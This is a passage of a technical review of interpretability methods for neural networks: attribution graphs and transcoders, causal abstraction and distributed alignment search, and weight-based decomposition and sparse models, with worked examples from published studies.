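For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed Haiku using parallel paths. One path estimated the answer as near 92. Another used the last digits, with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" that promoted answers ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which is plausible but doesn't match the graph.

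The interventions mostly supported the graph. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept its estimate of the sum's size. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading too much into the exact numbers.

They also explain why the model needs a feature for the pair of digits before it can have one for their sum. A feature's input is a weighted sum, so its inputs for different additions must satisfy

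input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4).

If the feature is active on both additions on the left, the left side is positive, so at least one input on the right must be positive too. A feature that reads the numbers directly therefore can't respond to all sums equal to 5 and only those. That requires an intermediate step, which the digit-pair features provide. This limit applies to the model's neurons as well as to the CLT.

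The same digit-pair feature was active in texts that don't mention addition. In a journal citation, for instance, the model can predict the year by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature in one such citation, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This result is better evidence of a general mechanism than a test on another addition problem would have been.

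The rhyming case concerns planning. Haiku had to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it" and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose a rhyme when it reached the last word. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the earlier word "like" by promoting features for comparisons.

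When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" and chose different words leading up to it. Edits to the planned word affected the ending only when the researchers made them at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected either "rabbit" or "green" there, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. However, they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the CLT may lack features for some planned words.

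### Where graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that these examples are successes. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts, the findings covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

One reason is that the features don't fully reproduce the model. The largest CLT for the 18-layer research model left 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained, and the one for Haiku left 21.7%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still cites 50% next-token agreement for replacement without error terms, the figure mentioned in the previous section. In one example, Haiku refused a message with scrambled letters that asked it to write malware. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to anything in the request.

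Newer CLTs do somewhat better on the graph's own measures. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) divides a fixed number of active features among the layers, depending on the token. Over 100 prompts, its graphs had an average replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness of 0.902, compared with 0.577 and 0.894 when every layer got the same number of features. In its graphs, 38% of the influence still passed through error terms.

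Frozen attention causes a different kind of failure, in which the graph is accurate but leaves out the interesting part. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues later found three features that marked correct answers, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

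In July 2025, a follow-up in Anthropic's research series, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, described how to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and add them to the graph. But the open-source library that Draye and colleagues released in 2026 still freezes attention, and they call including attention an important next step.

A graph also shows only active features, although an answer may depend on a feature being suppressed. In Haiku, features for familiar people suppress features for being unable to answer a question. To explain why Haiku makes up an answer, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but millions of other features were inactive too. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin".

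Finally, people have to read the graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues say takes "considerable time and effort". A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and its features may be narrower than the concepts a person would use. In one of their tests, Haiku completed twelve prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. Grouping the features by hand helps, but it loses information and depends on the judgement of whoever does it.

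### Features or neurons

It is also debatable whether learned features are the right nodes for a graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them clearly better than neurons on all their measures. But in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many features were close copies of individual neurons. In late layers, these copies accounted for about half of all feature activity. In graphs from all but one of the transcoders tested, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers. The remaining features varied more between training runs, and their responses to small changes in the input matched those of the original MLP less well.

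Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model from neurons, keeping only the most active ones in each layer and training a linear correction to the result. On Gemma 3 4B, it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but its next-token predictions were closer to the original model's. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to improve reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

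Transcoders still have advantages over neurons. Neurons respond to a clear concept mainly when they are highly active, and they seldom represent narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with almost never for neurons. Graphs made from neurons also had lower replacement scores than graphs from one leading family of transcoders, but not lower than graphs from another. A cautious reader might give more weight to a node that reappears in another training run of the transcoder than to one that has appeared in only one.

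### Images and agent memory

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended attribution graphs to models that take pictures as well as text. They trained transcoders for all 34 MLPs of Gemma-3-4B's language component, which receives each picture as 256 tokens. They showed the model a picture of Mars with the text "This is the planet", then suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth. Both the later features and the output changed to match.

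This resembles the California swap but tests less, because Yang and colleagues ran their experiments on Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLPs. The result therefore shows how the replacement model behaves. They tracked how well each transcoder fitted its layer but do not report how often the complete replacement agrees with Gemma, so it is hard to judge how far the finding applies to the original model.

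They also traced a mistake in which Gemma counted five fingers in a picture of a six-fingered hand. The graph led from the picture through a visual feature for hands and features for the number 5 to the answer. The researchers found no feature for six. Apparently the model recognised a hand and answered with the usual number, although the component that processes the picture may not have passed on information about the extra finger. Making a graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, but collecting examples to interpret about 1,000 features took 20 hours of processor time, and experts then had to group the features by hand.

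*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) used the same model, with transcoders that left only 4.9% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained on average. Removing the parts of a picture that the transcoders had marked as important for a word in the caption lowered the word's probability more than removing the parts chosen with sparse autoencoders. When the question was unrelated to the picture, such as one about the capital of France, removing the marked parts made almost no difference. These tests support the claim about which parts of the picture matter, but not the steps the transcoders trace from the picture to the word.

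They also tried to detect made-up answers from the shape of the graph, using five measures such as path length and the distance between connected tokens. On 150 answers, a classifier scored 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Random guessing happened to score 0.55 on the same small sample, so the signal is weak.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* applies attribution graphs to AI agents that store facts about a user between conversations. The agent extracts a fact from a conversation, decides whether to add it to its memory or change an existing entry, and later uses the stored facts to answer a question. A wrong answer may come from an error in any of these steps. The researchers made 200 graphs for each step in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and identified features that recurred across the graphs for each step.

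Agreement between the replacement and the original is 98.7% for the largest model, the same as reported earlier for the smallest, and 97.3% for the two models in between. The prompts were narrow, with 50 for each step, and all ended in a fixed format that limited what could come next. As in the work of Yang and colleagues, the interventions took place in the replacement model, with attention frozen. This is still a concern, though the high agreement reduces it.

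To diagnose a wrong answer, the researchers removed each step's characteristic features in turn and blamed the step whose removal most reduced the probability of the answer. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this identified the faulty step in 76.2% of 193 failures, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the agent's records, a difference of about six cases. The method was less accurate for the 4-billion-parameter model (57.1%) and for the largest model (70.4%), whose computation seems to be spread over more features. The diagnosis can be useful even without a correct account of how each step works, because it needs only features that distinguish the steps.

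## Matching a proposed algorithm to the network

Researchers can start with a guess about the algorithm and look for the parts of the network that carry it out, whereas with an attribution graph they start with features and have to work out what the features do together. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) describes how to test such a guess. Researchers write the algorithm as a causal model, which shows how each value depends on earlier ones, and match each intermediate value to a location in the network, such as a group of neurons. They then change a value in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and compare the two answers. If the answers agree for every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

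### Swapping an intermediate value

Suppose a network adds three whole numbers from 0 to 9, called a, b and c. The proposed algorithm computes a + b first and then adds c, and the hypothesis is that a location L in the network holds a + b.

To test this, the researcher picks a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, replacing the base's a + b with the source's gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. In the network, the researcher runs the source input, records the activations at L, and copies them into L while running the base input. This procedure is called an interchange intervention. If the network then outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed one test.

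One test is weak evidence. Each number in this source is 3 larger than in the base, so the network would also answer 12 if L held b + c or a + c. Another source, (2, 5, 9), tells these cases apart:

| Value at L | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (2, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 10 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

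Causal abstraction requires agreement on every pair of inputs, and here there are a million pairs. Real networks rarely manage this, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (1/n) Σ [network(b, L ← s) = algorithm(b, V ← s)].

The sum covers n pairs of a base b and a source s. V is the algorithm's intermediate value, the arrow means "replaced by its value on", and the bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. If L held b + c, the hypothesis that it held a + b would still score 0.067, because the answers match whenever a and c differ by the same amount between the base and the source. A task with only two possible answers has a much higher chance level, so an IIA needs to be compared with a baseline.

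If the answer always uses the base's c, the later layers don't take c from L, even if a probe can detect it there.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that predict whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not", and a tree of logical steps determined the right answer. A BERT model that scored 88% partly matched this tree, while a recurrent network that scored 46% showed no such structure.

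### Variables spread over many neurons

Searching through groups of neurons can miss a variable that the network stores as a direction. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two neurons. The network computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false. Its neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

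h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q, h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q.

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The base input has p = 0 and q = 1, and the source input has p = 1 and q = 1. Replacing the base's p with the source's should change the output to "true". Replacing the base's h₁ with the source's gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is still "false" and h₁ doesn't represent p. But rotating the two neurons' values back by 20 degrees gives coordinates equal to p and q. If the researcher replaces the base's p coordinate with the source's and then reapplies the 20-degree rotation, the sum is 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

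In a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The method multiplies the base and source activations by a rotation matrix R, takes the first k coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and reverses the rotation:

h_new = R⁻¹(first k coordinates of R·h_source, other coordinates of R·h_base).

The network continues its computation from h_new. Gradient descent adjusts R to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed.

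Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network trained to compare two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, as in (A, A, B, B) or (A, B, C, D). The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. In the network's first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, compared with 0.60 for a search through groups of neurons and 0.73 for the neurons closest to the learned rotation. These scores were measured on the same swaps used to train the rotation.

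Even a perfect IIA doesn't establish what the location contains. Geiger and colleagues also studied a BERT model that judges, for example, whether "talking to someone in a taxi" entails "talking to someone in a car". An algorithm with a variable for "the first word entails the second" reached an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation split that variable's subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. Copying both words also copies the relation between them, so the swaps would have succeeded even if the model had not yet computed the relation. The same check on the equality network scored about 0.5, which is chance, so that network apparently stored the relation itself.

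### Price comparisons in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca's task was to answer "yes" if an amount fell inside a given price range, such as $1.30 to $8.55, and "no" otherwise. It answered correctly 85% of the time.

DAS needs a separate run for every possible subspace size k, which is impractical when each activation has 4,096 numbers. Wu and colleagues' version, Boundless DAS, learns the size together with the rotation. It gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much to take from the source, and training gradually pushes each weight toward 0 or 1. Successful searches ended with 5 to 10% of the coordinates selected for each variable.

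They tested four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

| Intermediate values in the algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range as a single unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

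Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the limits. Some of the swaps are strict tests of this. With a range of $2 to $5, the right answer is "no" for both $1 and $7. But if the $1 input receives the $7 input's result for the lower limit, the algorithm with two checks predicts "yes", whereas copying the $7 input's answer would give "no".

The learned rotations also worked on prompts outside their training. A rotation trained on the range $5.49 to $8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 there and 0.95 on $2.51 to $5.51. Rotations for the two checks scored 0.83 both when unrelated text came before the instruction and when the instruction asked for "True" or "False". As a control, Wu and colleagues ran the search on a model of the same design with random weights. The best IIA was 0.69, close to the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, and it fell to zero on the new prompts.

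The transfer tests are better evidence than the scores in the table, because those scores are the best across many layers, many token positions and three training runs. Wu and colleagues also compared only the algorithms they had thought of. The tiny XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied perfectly matched two rival algorithms, so Alpaca might also match algorithms that Wu and colleagues didn't test.

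Later studies use variations of this method. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) uses DAS to look for number variables. It chooses the subspace size by repeated training and scores the result on swaps held out from training. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses causal abstraction to study how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts such as months, and concludes that the model uses base-10 addition. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes DAS with any learnable, reversible function in place of the rotation.

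### The subspace illusion

DAS looks for a direction that changes the answer in the right way, which may not be the direction the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number x. Its three neurons hold (x, 0, x), and its output is

2h₂ + h₃.

So h₃ carries the number, h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ could have an effect but is always zero. Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5, with activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A researcher swaps along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The base and source differ along this direction because h₁ differs, and moving the base to the source's position gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had copied x from the source. But h₃ is still 1, and the output changed because of h₂, which is zero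 in normal use.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then describes John giving something to someone, the model completes it with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, while the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this position in that MLP and another in the residual stream. They measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average, as intended.

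| Part swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that cannot affect the layer's output, like h₁ in the small network. The MLP converts 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect in the MLP but little of it in the residual stream, so Makelov and colleagues regard the residual-stream direction as faithful. They supported this view with further experiments on the model's mechanism.

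In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They consider 4.2% a failure to find anything, because work such as the Alpaca study reports much higher scores. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so one that removes nearly half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

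Wu and colleagues mainly argue that a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part, because activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore. They apply the test to h₃, which everyone agrees carries the number. When they remove its disconnected part, the swap from 1 to 5 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test h₃ seems to be an illusion as well.

That figure depends on whether the direction is rescaled after the disconnected part is removed. The removal shortens the direction from length 1 to about 0.45, and Wu and colleagues leave it at that length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap with a direction of length 1. If the shortened direction is scaled back to length 1, the output is 5 again. The supposedly illusory direction then gives 5 too, because only one direction affects this network's output. We therefore can't tell from this small network whether the test works.

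Wu and colleagues also suggest that the network copies its input in two ways, as in x − x + x. In GPT-2, this would mean that the MLP carries the name's position twice, with opposite effects, and that swapping one direction disturbs the balance. It would also explain why swapping the whole layer does almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but find it implausible, because their results suggest that such directions exist in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate. In either case, anyone who swaps a direction should also swap the whole component. If only swapping the direction has an effect, the component's normal contribution probably didn't change the answer.

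### Any network, any algorithm

A rotation can only find variables that the network stores along straight directions. The general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) allows any one-to-one translation between activations and variables, and some variables may need it, since there is evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on the translation, which they call the alignment map, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The proof makes five assumptions:

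- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

In the addition example, suppose the network computes b + c first, but the researcher proposes that it computes a + b first. Because every input has its own activation, the map can work like a lookup table. It converts the activation for (1, 2, 3) into a list with a + b = 3 in one slot and a code for the whole input in the others. Swapping in the value from (4, 5, 6) changes the 3 to a 9. No input produces a 9 together with the code for (1, 2, 3), so the map can assign this combination to any unused activation, including one from which the later layers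 output 12. Doing the same for every pair of inputs gives a perfect IIA, even though the map computes a + b and the network does not.

The proof shows only that such a map exists. To see whether training can find one, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. In small networks with random weights, they reached an IIA above 0.8 on the equality task, where chance is 0.5. They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm had one variable, for the order of the names. The fit was near perfect in models of every size with random weights, although such models can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the network succeeds.

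Some matches failed in practice. For an algorithm that only copies the first object in the equality task, the IIA stayed at about 0.5, apparently because the reversible network was too small. In the Pythia experiment, the IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The map had learned something about particular names, but a variable for their order should work with any names.

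### Restricting the map

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is good reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly. A high IIA with a linear map supports the claim that later layers respond to a variable that a rotation can isolate. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex map scored near 1 from the start. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues find the linear result more convincing but admit they can't justify this formally.

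If a variable might be non-linear, a researcher can report the IIA for maps of increasing complexity, so that readers see how much of the score depends on the map. Running the same search on a network with random weights shows what score the map can achieve by itself, and testing on new names or instructions shows whether it has memorised examples. The Alpaca study included both checks. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) simplifies the network by keeping some activations and replacing the rest, and it swaps only the activations it kept. Because it learns no map, the score can't come from one, but the method also doesn't search for variables spread across neurons.

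A linear map is not always restrictive enough, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show. Imagine that a language model stores the gender of a sentence's subject as g, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the number of the verb as n, which is negative for "is" and positive for "are". Gender has no effect on the verb. Both "the man" and "the woman" have n = −1. A linear map can nevertheless use the coordinates

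z₁ = g, z₂ = n − g.

The coordinates (z₁, z₂) are (−1, 0) for "the man" and (1, −2) for "the woman". Copying z₁ from the woman to the man gives (1, 0). Converting back, g is 1 and n is z₁ + z₂ = 1, so the model writes "the man are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although the map created that connection. Rotations are safer but can still cause this error. A 45-degree rotation would move n only to 0 in this example, but to 2 if the model stored gender as −3 and 3.

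Sutter and colleagues created this false link between gender and verb in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. They then used the same kind of map to look for a more plausible variable in Llama 3.1 8B, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Adding 27 + 64 requires carrying a 1 and adding 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying the carry from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map found it.

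Several checks suggest that Llama doesn't add this way. Deleting the two coordinates lowered its accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%, though other components may have compensated. The researchers could also connect the information about carrying to changes other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would need. Llama may still store a carry variable non-linearly.

The clearest check was to move activations around the plane of the two coordinates and record the model's answers. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, activations from singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the gender link and the carry, activations from both groups of inputs lay in a neutral region, and the direction separating the groups was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. This check can catch cases that a search for unnatural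 activations would miss, because the swap may move an activation to a place the model normally reaches from other inputs.

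## Explanations learned from the weights

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and alignment maps all learn from activations, and can all show structure that the network doesn't use. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, argues that reading activations doesn't directly explain the computations behind them. Those computations lie in the weights. A transcoder is meant to describe them, but it replaces the layer with a different kind of function. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that this makes it hard to relate the transcoder's features to the real weights, or to predict what an edit to the weights would do.

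Some researchers split the weights of an existing network into readable parts, a method called parameter decomposition. Others train a new network with so few connections that people can read its weights directly.

### Splitting up the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all the weights of a network as one long list, θ, and writes θ as a sum of components, P₁ + P₂ + … . Each component is as long as θ, so it can involve any neurons in any layers. The method is based on the idea that a network doesn't need everything it has learned for every input. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should change only what the network writes about the colour of the sky.

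The earlier example of three features in two dimensions shows what a good decomposition looks like. The columns of the weight matrix W are the three feature directions, and the network computes ReLU(WᵀWx). The natural components are three matrices that each keep one column of W and set the others to zero. When only feature 1 is active, the first component alone gives the readouts (1, 0, 0). The full matrix gives the same readouts after the ReLU, so the other two components aren't needed then. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, couldn't find all three components because it gives at most two for a matrix with two rows.

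APD has to discover such components through training, with three losses:

faithfulness = mean squared difference between θ and P₁ + P₂ + …

minimality = difference between the outputs with weights θ and with weights κ(x)

simplicity = Σ λᵖ, with p between 0 and 1.

Braun and colleagues use "faithfulness" narrowly, to mean that the components add up to the original weights. This is a weak requirement by itself because countless sets of components have the same sum. For the minimality loss, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output for an input x. It adds up the k components with the largest estimated effects to get κ(x), then runs the network with κ(x) as its weights. In the simplicity loss, the λ are the singular values of the active components' matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. With p = 0.5, two singular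 values of 1 add 2 to the loss, while a single value of 2 adds about 1.41, so training favours components that act along few directions.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy problems. The first was the network above, with more features. For five features in two dimensions and for 40 in ten, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions (cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996), but were only 89% and 94% as long as they should have been. In the second problem, a network with 50 neurons computed x + ReLU(x) separately for 100 inputs, so the functions had to share neurons. APD found a component for each function. Removing half of the components usually changed the output little if the components for the active inputs were kept, although some components also computed part of another function. The third problem spread the 50 neurons over two layers. APD found components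 that spanned both layers, but it made more errors.

The method needs too much memory for real models, because each component takes as much as the whole network. The results also depend heavily on k, and nobody knows in advance how many components a real model uses at once.

### Random removal

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dealt with both problems. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into subcomponents of the simplest possible kind:

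W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … .

Each subcomponent reads the layer's input along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. Storing a subcomponent therefore requires only these two short lists of numbers, not a copy of the network. Researchers can later group subcomponents that work together.

SPD also drops k and the gradient estimates. Instead, small networks learn to predict how important each subcomponent is for a given input, as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by

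m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays whole, while one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount. The output has to stay close to the original's whatever the random numbers are. A penalty on Σ gᵖ pushes the importances down, and the requirement that the subcomponents add up to the weights remains.

The randomness prevents SPD from discarding subcomponents that the network uses but whose effects cancel out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that completely removes everything it marks as unimportant could discard them. If SPD randomly keeps 90% of the first and 20% of the second, the output is off by 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. SPD can only avoid such errors by marking both as important.

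On the first toy problem, SPD recovered the directions perfectly and the lengths to within about 1%. In the 50-neuron network, it disagreed with APD about the weights that carry the neurons' results back to the residual stream. APD had found roughly one component per function, whereas SPD found a single large component made of 50 subcomponents that worked together. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because k was badly chosen. They had not been sure of the right answer beforehand, so this result wasn't a test against a known answer.

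Another toy network had a middle layer that passed on two numbers unchanged. SPD could use up to 20 subcomponents there and used two, while APD failed on this network. A transcoder could keep adding features for such a layer, each for a smaller set of inputs, which researchers call feature splitting. SPD can't do this because, with the extra subcomponents, the total would no longer match the layer's weights.

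### From toys to language models

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applied the method to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Its version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a search for the values of r that damage the output most. VPD found about 10,000 subcomponents in use across the model, and an average token needed 205 of them. When the researchers varied the number of subcomponents available from half to four times the usual number, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders on the same model, the number in regular use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

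VPD also decomposes attention, which most attribution graphs treat as fixed. An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a query, computed at the position that receives information, with a key computed at each position that might supply it. In the model's second layer, one head attends mostly to the previous token. The researchers traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. Both are spread over several heads, so studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of the mechanism. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query subcomponent had little effect.

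The decomposition is far from exact. With all the subcomponents in place, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the important ones, it did as well as the original had after 8 to 12%. Models learn fastest early in training, so this corresponds to a rise in prediction loss of only 2.71 to about 3. The adversarial test is more worrying. After 20 steps of searching for harmful values of r, the gap between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 (0 means identical), but after 160 steps it was 25. VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy when each method used its normal training, but this advantage disappeared when both were trained for the same goal.

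The researchers called VPD, the approach in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, "more-or-less ready" for models people care about when they announced the paper. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) got worse results with VPD in *Weights Read and Write Features*, which also introduces their own method, ASPD. They applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three models, then asked a language model to pick the odd one out of five passages, four of which activated the same component. Guessing would score 0.20 on this test.

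| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

ASPD ties each component to a sparse feature of the activations and switches the component on only when that feature is active. It trains the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix, so the training signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers. Cao and colleagues used it to decompose all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. In larger models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B with about 8 billion weights, they decomposed single matrices. They also edited Qwen's weights by removing the components most closely linked to a feature. This was 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random components, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

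ASPD drops two of the requirements that set parameter decomposition apart. Its components don't have to add up to the weights, and the network's output doesn't have to be preserved when components are randomly removed. Cao and colleagues left these requirements out because they had mixed or negative effects on the scores. But the scores measure whether components are readable and useful for editing, while the requirements were meant to stop a method from producing components that the network doesn't have. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach, so ASPD may share the transcoder's faults. So far, the method that keeps both requirements has worked on a model of 67 million weights, while ASPD has reached models with billions.

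### Networks trained to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train transformers in which almost all the weights are zero, to avoid having to untangle them. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share they keep shrinks during training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

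Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. To find that circuit, they trained an on/off switch for every node, where a node is a neuron or a single number that a layer reads or writes. Switched-off nodes stay at their average value, and training balances accuracy on the task against the number of nodes left on.

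One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough for a person to check them all.

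Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than equally accurate circuits in a dense model (one with mostly non-zero weights) that predicted code just as well. Removing a circuit from the sparse model badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

A second circuit led to a prediction about new inputs. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but in 100 tokens they give 0.02. The model should therefore fail on long nested lists, and it did, even when no parts of it were removed. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is better evidence than the circuit's size because it was tested on the whole model,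 with inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced the size comparison, but also found that small circuits can be misleading. Drori made up a nonsense task in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got over 95% right. A sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.

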